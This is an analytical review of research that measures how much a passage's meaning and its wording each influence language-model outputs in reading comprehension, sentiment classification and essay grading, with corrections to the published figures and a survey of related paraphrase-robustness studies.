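In every dataset, the question has more influence than the passage, and the passage's content has more influence than its wording. The wording accounts for between 4% (Cambridge) and 13% (MCTest) of the total influence.

Because the correct option always comes first, these figures measure how much the questions vary in difficulty for the model, not which answer it picks. The semantic influence of 0.108 nats on RACE++ means that questions about some passages were harder for Llama-2 than questions about others.

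The arrangement of the answer options could also affect Llama-2's answers. If the correct option is labeled A in every prompt, any tendency to choose A will raise the model's accuracy.

The linguistic influence compares the eight paraphrases only with each other, not with the original, so it misses any difficulty they all share and can be small even when paraphrasing lowers accuracy considerably. On the Cambridge dataset, accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points after paraphrasing, more than on the other two, but the linguistic influence was the smallest of the three, at 0.012 nats.

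### Other models, questions and prompts

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with RoBERTa and Longformer, two older models that score each option separately, so the order of the options cannot affect their scores. Each cell below gives the question's share of the total influence, followed by the semantic share of the passage's influence.

| Dataset | Llama-2 | RoBERTa | Longformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
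| MCTest | 54.7% / 70.6% | 55.2% / 67.0% | 53.5% / unclear |
| RACE++ | 56.1% / 82.5% | 56.3% / 81.4% | 58.6% / 83.2% |
| Cambridge | 72.7% / 83.8% | 74.9% / 77.5% | 69.9% / 81.0% |

The question's share is highest on the Cambridge dataset for all three models. But all three learned the task from RACE exams, so they may share tendencies that other models lack.

Llama-2's accuracy fell sharply on the Cambridge paraphrases, while RoBERTa's fell by only 4.1 points and Longformer's by 2.1. If the paraphrases had left out facts needed to answer the questions, all three models should have had large falls. Llama-2 may have been more sensitive to the new style. Its published accuracy could also be wrong, since it is identical to RoBERTa's, at 69.4%.

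Changing the questions had a larger effect than changing the model. With GPT-4's easy questions about RACE++ passages, the passage's influence was 0.145 nats, more than the question's 0.121. The linguistic influence was 0.044 nats, nearly twice the 0.023 in the main results.

Putting the question before the passage in Llama-2's prompt made little difference. On RACE++, the question's share rose from 56.3% to 56.7% and the semantic share from 82.1% to 82.3%. The largest changes were on MCTest, where the question's share rose from 54.7% to 56.6% and the semantic share fell from 70.6% to 67.2%.

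Several of the published numbers conflict:

- The text ranks the semantic share highest on MCTest and lowest on the Cambridge dataset, but the table shows the opposite. The table is probably right, because the text supports its ranking by noting that MCTest's passages are the most alike in meaning, which would normally make the semantic share low.
- On RACE++, the question and passage influences add up to 0.292 nats, but the stated total is 0.298. The stated percentages suggest that the question's influence should be 0.167 nats, not 0.161.
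- Longformer's semantic and linguistic influences on MCTest are the same as Llama-2's, 0.068 and 0.028 nats. They add up to 0.096, although Longformer's passage influence is 0.133.
- The Llama-2 results for RACE++ before filtering repeat RoBERTa's accuracies and its split of the passage's influence. The semantic influence is therefore 0.135 nats, more than the 0.120 for the whole passage.

The first two errors make no practical difference. The other two remove one of the nine semantic shares and make it impossible to tell how filtering affected the split between content and wording.

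### A rough correction for few questions

When each passage has only a few questions, the method counts some of the question's influence as the passage's. If the questions are independent and the differences between them are small, we can correct for this by multiplying the question's influence by $K/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of questions per passage, and subtracting the increase from the passage's semantic influence.

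MCTest has four questions per passage, and correcting for this raises its question influence from 0.116 to 0.155 nats. The semantic influence falls by the same amount, from 0.068 to 0.029, which makes it almost equal to the linguistic influence, which stays at 0.028. The table shows the same calculation for the other datasets, using their average numbers of questions. The corrected figures were calculated for this report and have not been published elsewhere.

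| Dataset | Question influence | Passage influence | Semantic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCTest | 0.116 → 0.155 | 0.096 → 0.057 | 71% → 51% |
| RACE++ | 0.161 → 0.221 | 0.131 → 0.071 | 83% → 68% |
| Cambridge | 0.211 → 0.258 | 0.079 → 0.032 | 84% → 63% |

The passage's share of the total falls from 45% to 27% on MCTest and from 27% to 11% on the Cambridge dataset. Wang and colleagues cite the 45% as evidence that the passage is important, but much of that share may come from MCTest having only four questions per story.

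The corrected values are uncertain. If the MCTest writers deliberately mixed easy and hard questions, so that the correlation between questions about the same story was −0.2, the semantic share would be about 66% instead of 51%. If Llama-2 instead made rare but confident mistakes, four questions might capture only 53% of the question's influence, as in the earlier toy case. The corrected question influence would then be 0.219 nats, more than the total of 0.212, leaving nothing for the passage. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a modest passage influence to almost none.

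The correction also doesn't change the linguistic influence, although that figure has its own errors. The evidence that content matters more than wording is therefore reasonably good for RACE++ but weak for MCTest.

### Do harder passages allow more varied questions?

Wang and colleagues conclude that exam writers can set questions with a wider range of difficulty on a harder passage, whereas a simple passage allows only easy questions. The comparison between datasets supports this. As Llama-2's accuracy falls from MCTest to RACE++ to the Cambridge dataset, the question's influence rises from 0.116 to 0.161 to 0.211 nats. It rises in the same order for RoBERTa and Longformer, and the order stays the same after the correction. But the three datasets come from different sources and differ in many ways besides difficulty.

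To compare passages within datasets, the researchers trained another model, ELECTRA-base, to classify RACE++ questions as easy, medium or hard, labels that correspond to middle-school, high-school and college exams. They trained separate versions on different parts of the input.

| Input | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (always guess the commonest level) | 61.6% |
| Question and options | 70.2% |
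| Passage | 84.9% |
| Passage and question | 84.7% |
| Passage, question and options | 84.7% |

The passage alone was enough for the highest accuracy, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the passage largely determines how complex a question is. However, each question is labelled by the exam its passage came from, so all questions about a passage share the same label. A classifier could score 100% by recognising college passages, even if half the questions about them were trivial. The result therefore shows that passages from different levels can be told apart, but it doesn't show that the passage determines how difficult each question is.

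They then used the classifier to rank the passages by difficulty and kept only the hardest. The question's share rose as they kept fewer, harder passages, both for RACE++ alone and for the three datasets together. It did not rise when they chose passages at random.

The selection itself could cause this rise. Keeping only the hardest passages leaves passages more similar in difficulty, so the passage's influence falls and the question's share rises, even if the questions are no more varied. In the earlier toy exam with one easier and one harder passage, the question's share is 32%. It becomes 100% if only one passage remains, whether that is the harder or the easier one. Random selection is a poor comparison because it keeps the full range of difficulty. A better test would keep only the easiest passages, or compare the question's influence in nats instead of its share.

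Length is another possible explanation. Passages average 209 words in MCTest, 278 in RACE++ and 683 in the Cambridge dataset. Within RACE++, the average rises from 200 words for middle school to 308 for high school and 375 for college. Wang and colleagues found that the question's share also rises strongly when they keep only the longest passages, and they suggest that a longer text offers more to ask about. They did not compare hard and easy passages of the same length, so the lesson for exam writers might be to choose longer passages rather than harder ones.

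It is also unclear what makes a passage hard in this analysis. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues describe challenging passages as "more difficult to read". But in their study of the Cambridge exams, Liusie and colleagues found that a standard readability formula gave B1 and B2 passages almost the same school grade (8.3 and 7.9). A classifier similar to ELECTRA-base was also given the questions and options, and it rated the two levels 49 and 78 out of 100, so it was evidently responding to something the formula does not measure.

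GPT-4's questions are further evidence that passages are only part of the explanation. On the same RACE++ passages, the question's influence was 0.121 nats with GPT-4's questions and 0.164 with the unfiltered exam questions. A hard passage may make varied questions possible, but how varied they are also depends on who writes them.

### Easier wording and correct answers

The linguistic influence measures how much wording matters, but not which wordings help. Wang and colleagues therefore compared all 28 pairs among the eight paraphrases of each text, checking whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability for the paraphrase with the higher reading-ease score. They left out the most uncertain outputs, which they regarded as guesses.

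In both reading comprehension and sentiment classification, the correct answer tended to get a higher probability with the easier version of a pair. The tendency was stronger for pairs whose reading-ease scores were at least 25 points apart, and stronger still for a gap of 50.

Simple language may make the relevant facts easier for a model to find. But the difficult paraphrases may also have lost more of the meaning, especially if the original texts were fairly easy and needed heavy rewriting to become difficult. To separate these explanations, a study could compare easy and difficult paraphrases that people have confirmed still contain the answer.

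A large experiment with people found a similar effect. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 participants read texts on six topics and answered multiple-choice questions. Some read the originals, and others read versions simplified by a Gemini-based system designed to lose as little information as possible. Simplification raised accuracy from 44.3% to 48.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.3 percentage points for the gain. The improvement persisted when participants could not look back at the text while answering.

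The gains tended to be larger for questions that few people had answered correctly after reading the original text. The three largest gains were 38, 28 and 28 points, all on biomedical texts from PubMed. This helps to explain why Sugawara and colleagues found no significant effect of readability when they compared different passages, since a gain of four points is easy to miss when the subject, questions and text all change together.

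### Rewording passages, questions and options

Most recent tests of paraphrasing measure accuracy, not influence, and many reword the question. The test most similar to the experiments on passages is by Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* They replaced Wikipedia passages in nine reading datasets with later versions of the same paragraphs, so real editors made the changes instead of a language model. They kept the questions and used only edits that left the answer somewhere in the passage.

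On two versions of SQuAD, the performance of 16 older models fell by at most 3.06% after the passages were edited. The kind of edit did not predict whether a model would fail, but its location was more informative. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged for 34.5% of the questions that at least one model got right before the edit and wrong afterwards, compared with 71.5% of the questions that every model got right both times. Much of a passage's wording may therefore have no effect on how models answer a given question, while a few words near the answer matter a lot. Some of the edits added details or updated facts, so this test does not isolate wording from meaning either.

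Rewording the questions themselves often has a larger effect. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with about 7 billion parameters answered science questions from the ARC dataset, and paraphrasing the questions lowered their accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points. For example, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on the easier questions.

Larger models vary widely in how much rewording affects their accuracy. Across six models in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that referred to things indirectly. On the indirect versions, Qwen3-235B, which had the highest original accuracy of the six (83.3%), lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o gained 0.6. An indirect reference may require extra knowledge to decode, so a fall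 on those versions is not purely an effect of wording. In *Brittlebench* (2026), rewording also affected models of different sizes, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and could change which model ranked higher.

Changes in accuracy can understate how often answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* tests 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, which they answer in their own words. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 was correct on 52.3% of the original questions. Taking its most common result across all wordings of each question raised this to 52.7%. But the most common result differed from the result for the original wording on 16.5% of the questions, and 30.8% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases they checked had the same meaning as the original,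 so faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain most of the changes.

*RoParQ* (2025) measures the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of each multiple-choice question, then averages over the questions, so gains on one question cannot cancel out losses on another.

The wording of the answer options also matters. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* used a common scoring method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each option. Replacing only the correct option with its highest-scoring paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8% for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 14% for one with 8 billion. Replacing only the wrong options in the same way lowered accuracy by about 12% and 13%, respectively. Choosing the highest-scoring of several paraphrases guarantees a change in one direction, so these figures show how much wording can matter,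 not its average effect.

The same experiments compared an English and a Spanish model trained on translations of the same documents. On the easier ARC questions, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3% when choosing between options. When they had to write the answers themselves, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The multiple-choice gap probably came from how familiar the options' wording was, not from a difference in knowledge.

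In Wang and colleagues' results, the question's influence includes such effects, so the share of the total influence that comes from the passage's wording (4% to 13%) doesn't show how much wording matters in the whole exam. Option wording may affect Llama-2 less, though, because it chooses a letter instead of scoring the text of each option.

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) kept a text fixed and varied the question about it. One text describes someone who wants to file a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed. A model might have to answer "Is this a courts question?" or "This is not a courts question, correct?" Other versions suggest a wrong category or add a misleading reason for choosing it. Across 756 legal, financial, medical and robotics cases, nine open models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters often had good average accuracy but almost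 never got every version of a question right.

That standard is very strict. Texts with yes-no questions have about 63 versions on average. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right for only about 4% of the texts. Many of the versions also differ in meaning, since a negated question needs the opposite answer. The near-zero score therefore shows that errors occur somewhere in a large set of questions, but not how many of those errors come from wording alone.

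### Do models and people find the same questions hard?

How useful these results are to exam writers depends on how closely models resemble candidates. Wang and colleagues rely on the match that Liusie and colleagues obtained by adjusting a model's probabilities. At level B1, the adjustment reduced the KL divergence from 5.04 to 0.18. The published figures for C2 are identical to those for B1, but another table shows very different model accuracies at the two levels, so the C2 result is probably a copying error.

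A more basic problem is that the probabilities used to calculate the influences are not the ones that resembled the candidates' choices. Liusie and colleagues chose their parameters to reproduce the candidates' results, and only about 60% of candidates answered a typical B1, B2 or C1 question correctly. Wang and colleagues instead calibrated the model's confidence to match its own accuracy, which is much higher.

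Later work suggests the resemblance is even weaker. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 504 Cambridge questions and 549 questions from American school tests. They averaged each model's probabilities over four orders of the options and fitted a temperature to match the human answers as closely as possible.

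The comparison also included a simple baseline that gives the correct option the same probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the wrong options. It uses the answer key but no information about which questions are hard or which wrong options are tempting. Only a few very large models matched people significantly better than this baseline, and only on the B1 questions. Much of the improvement from adjusting a model's probabilities may therefore come from making them less extreme and putting more weight on the correct answer.

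The models did somewhat better at predicting which questions people would get right. The best results in the study were on the Cambridge B1 questions, where the correlation between a model's probability for the correct option and the proportion of candidates who chose it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. The models resembled each other more than they resembled people, so agreement between Llama-2, RoBERTa and Longformer is weak evidence about human candidates.

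*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* treats 21 models as a class of students and counts a question as hard if many of them get it wrong. On the Cambridge dataset, the rank correlation between this measure and the difficulty for people was only 0.31. Of the hardest third of questions, 22% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. Telling a model to behave like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than 1%.

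Stronger models also leave less variation to divide between meaning and wording. GPT-5 answered 95.8% of the Cambridge questions correctly. If it also gave the correct option an average probability of 95.8% and split the rest evenly among the other three, its average output with the correct option listed first would have an entropy of 0.22 nats. The total influence could not exceed that, whereas Llama-2's total was 0.290 nats.

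## What do sentiment classification and essay grading show?

Sentiment classification is a simpler test of the method than reading comprehension. The text is the only element, so a shortage of questions cannot distort the result. The labels also stay in a fixed order rather than being rearranged to put the correct one first. The total influence therefore measures how much the text affects the model's choice between "positive" and "negative".

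Wang and colleagues took 500 texts from each of five datasets and tested RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. For reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon, they used versions trained only on IMDb's film reviews. For SST-2 and TweetEval, they used versions trained on each dataset's own texts. The TweetEval task has four classes (joy, sadness, optimism and anger), so its total influence can reach 1.386 nats, compared with 0.693 for the others. The table gives influences in nats, and all columns except the last are for RoBERTa.

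| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy, originals → paraphrases | Total influence | Linguistic influence | Linguistic share | Linguistic share, DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb | 226 | 94.8% → 93.4% | 0.472 | 0.028 | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Yelp | 133 | 94.3% → 93.9% | 0.472 | 0.027 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Amazon | 74 | 91.0% → 89.5% | 0.361 | 0.036 | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| SST-2 | 20 | 87.4% → 82.5% | 0.210 | 0.039 | 18.6% | 16.5% |
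| TweetEval | 17 | 85.2% → 74.5% | 0.570 | 0.101 | 17.8% | 14.5% |

A second table in the same paper gives different IMDb figures for RoBERTa, with 94.0% accuracy on paraphrases and a linguistic share of 5.8%, but the difference is too small to matter.

### How much comes from the label alone?

Any accurate classifier will have a high semantic share if the dataset has about as many positive reviews as negative ones, so a share of 94% is weaker evidence than it may seem that a classifier responds to meaning.

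Suppose a classifier is right about 94% of paraphrases and always gives its chosen label a probability of 94%. Its average output is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, while each output has an entropy of 0.227 nats. The total influence is the difference, 0.466 nats, which is close to the 0.472 measured for IMDb.

The reviews fall into two groups, those whose correct label is positive and those whose correct label is negative. The average probability of the correct label in each group is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.7%, which gives an entropy of 0.352 nats. The two groups therefore account for 0.693 − 0.352 = 0.341 nats, or 73% of the total. Grouping the paraphrases by the review they came from divides these two groups further, which cannot lower the figure. The semantic share is therefore at least 73%, even if the classifier ignores everything about a review's meaning except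 whether it is favourable.

This minimum is lower when the classifier is less accurate. The same calculation gives 59% for the Amazon paraphrases, where accuracy is 89.5%, and 40% for SST-2, where it is 82.5%. The measured semantic share is also lower on SST-2, at 81% compared with 90% on the Amazon paraphrases. Some of the difference between datasets may therefore come from the classifier's accuracy.

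The semantic share can also be high even when many reviews have a paraphrase that changes the label. If the same 94%-confident classifier switches its label on one of a review's seven paraphrases, that review contributes 0.253 nats of linguistic influence. If this happened to 11% of the reviews and the others had no variation, the average would match the published 0.028 nats, and the semantic share would still be 94%.

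Measuring the shares separately for positive and negative reviews would be more informative, because the total would no longer include the difference between the labels. In the example, the total would fall to 0.125 nats. Linguistic influence would still be 0.028 nats, so its share would rise from 6% to 22%.

### Why is the linguistic share higher for short texts?

Wang and colleagues suggest that a long text has more chances to repeat its sentiment, so the output depends less on any particular choice of words. In a long review, a critic might call a film dull, complain about the script and advise readers to stay at home. If a paraphraser softens "dull", the other two remarks still make the verdict clear.

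The averages broadly fit this explanation, though IMDb reviews have about the same linguistic share as Yelp reviews despite being 70% longer. But the paraphrases of short texts may also have changed more in meaning, since the embeddings of one text's paraphrases are more than three times as spread out for SST-2 and TweetEval as for IMDb. For example, a paraphraser that leaves "if overlong" out of "a gripping, if overlong, thriller" removes the only criticism.

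The linguistic share is higher for SST-2 than for IMDb mostly because the total is lower. The linguistic influence is only 39% higher, at 0.039 nats compared with 0.028, while the total is less than half as large. If SST-2 had the same total as IMDb, 0.472 nats, its linguistic share would be about 8%. The main question is therefore why the content of short reviews has so little influence on the output.

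One reason may be that a single sentence gives the classifier less evidence. Another may be that the paraphrases are blander than the originals. If all seven paraphrases weaken a reviewer's opinion equally, the linguistic influence does not rise, but the classifier becomes less certain, so the total falls and the linguistic share rises. In the simple model of an equally confident classifier, a fall in accuracy from 87.4% to 82.5%, like that on SST-2, would reduce the total from 0.314 to 0.229 nats.

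Language models often alter the sentiment of texts they rewrite. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) describes a text that a sentiment model scored 0.58 for negative and 0.01 for positive. After Llama paraphrased it, the scores were 0.08 and 0.21. Many paraphrases in that study had high BERTScores even though their sentiment had shifted. In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1 rewrote argumentative texts to improve them, and the sentiment scores of nearly three-quarters of them changed by more than 20%.

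The direction of the change varies. *CLEAR* found that tone became more neutral overall. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) describes a similar effect in summaries, where training on human feedback gradually weakens phrases such as "deeply concerning". But in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), language models that revised essays increased positive vocabulary by 37% to 54% and negative vocabulary by 24% to 38%, whereas people's revisions usually changed each emotional category by less than 5%. These studies make it plausible that Wang and colleagues' prompts changed sentiment, but none of them used those prompts, so they don't show how often this happened.

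The accuracy results give mixed evidence. On SST-2, paraphrasing lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 4.9 points and DistilBERT's by 4.3, which would be expected if some paraphrases had lost the original sentiment. On TweetEval, RoBERTa lost 10.7 points but DistilBERT only 2.4, although both classified the same paraphrases. RoBERTa may have relied more than DistilBERT on features of tweets that the paraphraser removed, such as hashtags.

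To decide between the explanations, researchers could have people rate the sentiment of every original and paraphrase without knowing which texts belong together. They would replace any paraphrase rated differently from its original, then recalculate the influences for long and short reviews with the same classifier. If the linguistic influence of short reviews stayed high, repetition in long texts would be the better explanation, but if it fell to the level of long reviews, changed meaning would be. Replacing paraphrases would be better than discarding whole reviews, since the discarded ones might be the hardest to classify.

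### Are tone and intensity part of the meaning?

Those raters would need to know whether a change of tone counts as a change of meaning, and researchers disagree on this. *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026) lists sentiment, formality and politeness as features of style that a rewriter can adjust "without altering the core content". Ziems, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing*, argue that reversing a text's sentiment also reverses its meaning. They propose a different task, in which the rewriter makes a negative text more positive without contradicting it.

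Wang and colleagues' ideal sentiment classifier responds only to meaning. This ideal makes sense only if sentiment is part of the meaning, because if sentiment were only style, a perfect classifier would respond to wording alone.

Word choice can also change an attitude without changing the facts. In *ENTRUST*, Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan (2021) rewrote arguments to give them more positive connotations (the associations that words carry) while keeping their denotation (what the words literally describe). They note that such differences can strongly affect people's opinions. Connotation is often the main evidence of sentiment. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), a language model rewrote informal messages to reverse their sentiment, mostly by changing keywords, phrases, tone and emoji.

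Intensity is harder to classify as meaning or wording. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, treat "The movie was good" and "The movie was great" as having the same meaning. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, point out that even changing "great" to "superb" may reasonably raise a sentiment score. Each view suits its own test, because Karanam and Bhargav mainly check whether a positive label stays positive, while Cho and colleagues use a numerical score.

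Wang and colleagues use two labels but measure the full probabilities, so intensity matters in their experiments too. Yelp reviews count as positive if the reviewer gave four or five stars and negative if they gave one or two. Reviewers who write "good" are probably more likely to have given a low rating than those who write "superb", so a well-calibrated classifier should be slightly less confident that a review with "good" is positive.

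For this task, it makes sense to count tone and intensity as meaning, and formality and sentence length as wording. But Wang and colleagues' prompts didn't ask for tone to be preserved, so a version for eleven-year-olds might replace "excruciating" with "very bad", and the method would count the effect of that change as linguistic influence. Some of the published linguistic shares may therefore come from models responding appropriately to a milder opinion.

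### Predicting sentiment from stop words

Wang and colleagues doubted their ideal because of evidence in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*. In that 2022 paper, Liusie, Raina and colleagues kept only the stop words in each text, shuffled them and trained BERT to predict the label from them. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on every dataset.

| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, shuffled stop words |
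| --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 97.6% | 77.3% |
| IMDb | 94.2% | 68.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 85.2% | 60.5% |
| SST | 92.4% | 60.3% |
| Twitter (emotions in two groups) | 98.4% | 57.8% |

Even a simple count of which stop words were more common in positive or negative training texts scored 70.4% on Yelp. Stop words therefore carry some information about the label, at least as a group.

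This does not show that ordinary classifiers depend heavily on stop words. When Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on complete IMDb reviews and then tested it on shuffled stop words, it scored 57.7%. It scored 53.7% on stop words from Rotten Tomatoes and 50.0% on those from Twitter. A similar model without BERT's earlier training on general text scored 60.0% on the IMDb stop words, and its predictions on complete tweets followed IMDb's stop-word patterns more closely than BERT's did. This earlier training seems to make a model less dependent on such patterns.

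Stop words can reflect a text's meaning as well as its wording. The list that Liusie and colleagues used includes "not", "no", "but" and "very", all of which can affect meaning. Other stop words may differ between texts partly because the writers have different things to say. For example, an angry restaurant review may describe what "they" did to "us", while a favourable one describes the food.

If a classifier relied on the pattern of "they" and "us", its linguistic share would depend on whether the paraphrases kept or varied that pattern, so the stop-word results are compatible with either a high or a low linguistic share.

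Stop words also do little to explain why the linguistic share differs between long and short texts. They predict sentiment less well in SST's short reviews than in IMDb's long ones, perhaps because a short review contains fewer of them, yet the linguistic share is higher for the short reviews.

### How consistent are newer models?

Recent studies mostly use *metamorphic testing* instead of measuring mutual information. They change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then count how often the output doesn't change as expected, so they don't need correct answers. For example, replacing a word with a synonym should leave a sentiment label unchanged, and adding a negation should usually reverse it.

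Karanam and Bhargav used about 200 short reviews to test a DistilBERT model trained on SST-2. The model kept the same label for every review after synonym replacement, for 98.5% after typing errors and for 96.5% after changes in word order. Its confidence changed by an average of about 0.001 for synonyms and 0.0005 for word order. But when they added a negation, the label changed for only 28.5% of the reviews. So a model can appear stable under rewording partly because it doesn't respond to small words that matter. The synonyms also came from a fixed list, which is a much easier test than rewriting the whole review.

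Cho and colleagues ran a far larger test on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. They applied many kinds of change to 1,000 reviews from SST-2, which produced about 75,000 sentiment tests. The models broke the expected relation in 25% of them. *LLMORPH* (2026), a description of the software, says that the sentiment task asks for a continuous score. The changes also included random characters, antonyms and negations. The 25% is therefore not the rate at which rewording changes a positive label to a negative one.

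Some tests checked whether the models recognised intensity. Adding emphatic adverbs should make the sentiment stronger, but the models broke this expectation in 14% of tests. The figure was 13% for changing full stops to exclamation marks and 21% for putting nouns and adjectives in capitals.

The violation rate for paraphrases was 17% across sentiment and three other tasks, but it was 10% when Cho and colleagues gave the models the same text twice. Much of the apparent sensitivity to paraphrases may therefore be random variation between runs. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a classifier's probabilities, which stay the same when the same text goes in again.

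Cho and colleagues also inspected 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults in the models. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the text, either too large or too small for the expected result. A language model, Hermes 2, had made the more complex changes, including the paraphrases.

Some changes in output are appropriate because the text contains new information. *WildFrame* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) added a clause of the opposite sentiment to each of 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews. For example, it extended "I won the highest prize" with "although I lost all my friends on the way". Eleven language models and groups of five people then judged the overall sentiment. Every model's shifts correlated with people's, with a coefficient of at least 0.52. The study shows how human answers can serve as a standard for when a model should change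 its own.

### When wording deserves credit

Such a standard matters even more in essay grading, because good writing is part of what graders reward. Wang and colleagues used essays from a 2012 Hewlett Foundation competition to test automated grading. They took responses to the first two of its eight writing prompts, which ask school students for an argument, and trained Llama-2 to grade them from 1 to 6. They then paraphrased 500 test essays at eight reading levels, measured the essays' influence separately for each prompt, and averaged the results.

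The essay's total influence was 0.399 nats. Its content accounted for 0.283 nats and its wording for 0.116, a linguistic share of 29.1%. Accuracy fell from 79.2% on the original essays to 64.4% on the paraphrases.

Length cannot explain this high share, since the essays average 383 words, far more than the IMDb reviews. The spread of the paraphrases' embeddings cannot explain it either, since it is 0.021 for the essays and 0.023 for IMDb, yet the linguistic influence is about four times as large for the essays. The grader may be responding to features of style that matter little for sentiment, but it also has more opportunities to change its answer because it chooses among six neighbouring grades instead of two opposite labels.

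The graders' instructions justify giving some weight to style. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) reproduces part of the human scoring guide for the first prompt. In that guide, an essay with the lowest score typically has few or vague details, but is also "awkward and fragmented" and may be hard to read. According to *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026), at least two people scored each essay, and their scores reflect organisation and sentence fluency as well as content.

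The fall in accuracy is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues compare the model's grade for each paraphrase with the grade that people gave the original essay. If GPT-3.5-turbo turns a fragmented essay into fluent prose, the paraphrase may deserve a higher grade, but a model that gives it one will count as wrong. A sophisticated essay rewritten for eleven-year-olds may deserve a lower grade.

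The model was more likely to give an essay its original grade when the paraphrase was easier to read. Eighth and tenth graders wrote the essays, so the easier versions may simply have been closer to the students' own writing than the versions for professionals were.

Part of the fall could also come from overlap between the training and test essays. Wang and colleagues report 3,583 training essays and 500 test essays. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) lists 1,783 essays for the first prompt and 1,800 for the second, which also add up to 3,583. Unless the test essays came from another source, the model had already trained on them and their grades. This would have given it an advantage on the originals that it partly lost on the paraphrases. The model went through the training essays only once, which would limit this effect but not rule it out.

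*Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.702 between length and score in the Hewlett essays, so a model could also learn to reward length itself. It would then change its grade whenever a paraphraser shortened an essay. The method would count this change as linguistic influence, although a shorter essay that makes the same points just as well should not lose marks.

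Researchers could find out how much of the 29.1% is appropriate by having experienced graders score the paraphrases without seeing the originals. If the graders' scores changed in the same way as the model's, the model's response to wording would be part of grading well. Researchers could also test versions that correct only spelling and grammar, or that change the length without adding or removing a point. A good grader should raise the grade for corrections when the scoring guide rewards them, but not for padding.

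## Does a change of meaning matter more than a mere rewording?

A semantic share covers every difference in content between the texts of a dataset at once, but people often have a narrower question. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a model's diagnosis depends on the patient's gender. The obvious test is to change "he" to "she" and "male" to "female" in a patient's description, leave the rest alone, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

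An edit that changes a text's meaning, such as a gender swap, also changes its wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call this a compound treatment, a term from epidemiology, because it combines the change of interest with incidental changes in wording. A model that is sensitive to any edit will change some of its answers after a gender swap, even if gender itself has no effect on them.

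### Paraphrases as a control

To address this, they compared the edit with a paraphrase of about the same size. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of four-option medical exam questions, and left out questions where gender is clinically relevant. In one version of each question, they swapped all the gendered words. In another, GPT-5.2 paraphrased a randomly chosen sentence. They tested two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

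| Model size | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | Divergence, gender swap | Divergence, paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.101 | 0.096 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.041 | 0.032 |

Swapping gender changed the smaller model's diagnosis in one case out of seven (first column), but paraphrasing changed almost as many answers. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so these results don't show that the model's diagnosis depends on gender. For the larger model, the gender swap had a small but statistically significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing (p = 0.04).

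The last two columns give the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's outputs before and after the edit. The same formula gives the linguistic influence of a text with two wordings, so the comparison measures a change of meaning the same way as a change of wording.

The two edits need to be about the same size because larger paraphrases change more answers. In a separate test on medical advice, Yang and colleagues found that as the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. They therefore gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. To match a gender swap that changed one token, for example, it replaced "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache". Counting tokens is still a rough way to match edits, since a gender swap mostly changes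 pronouns and other common words, while a paraphrase may reword a symptom.

*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses the same kind of control to study systems that look up documents before answering. It blanks out the answer in one version of the retrieved text and an equally long stretch of other text in a second version. The difference between the resulting drops in performance is an estimate of how much it helps to have the answer in the text.

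### How much survives the comparison?

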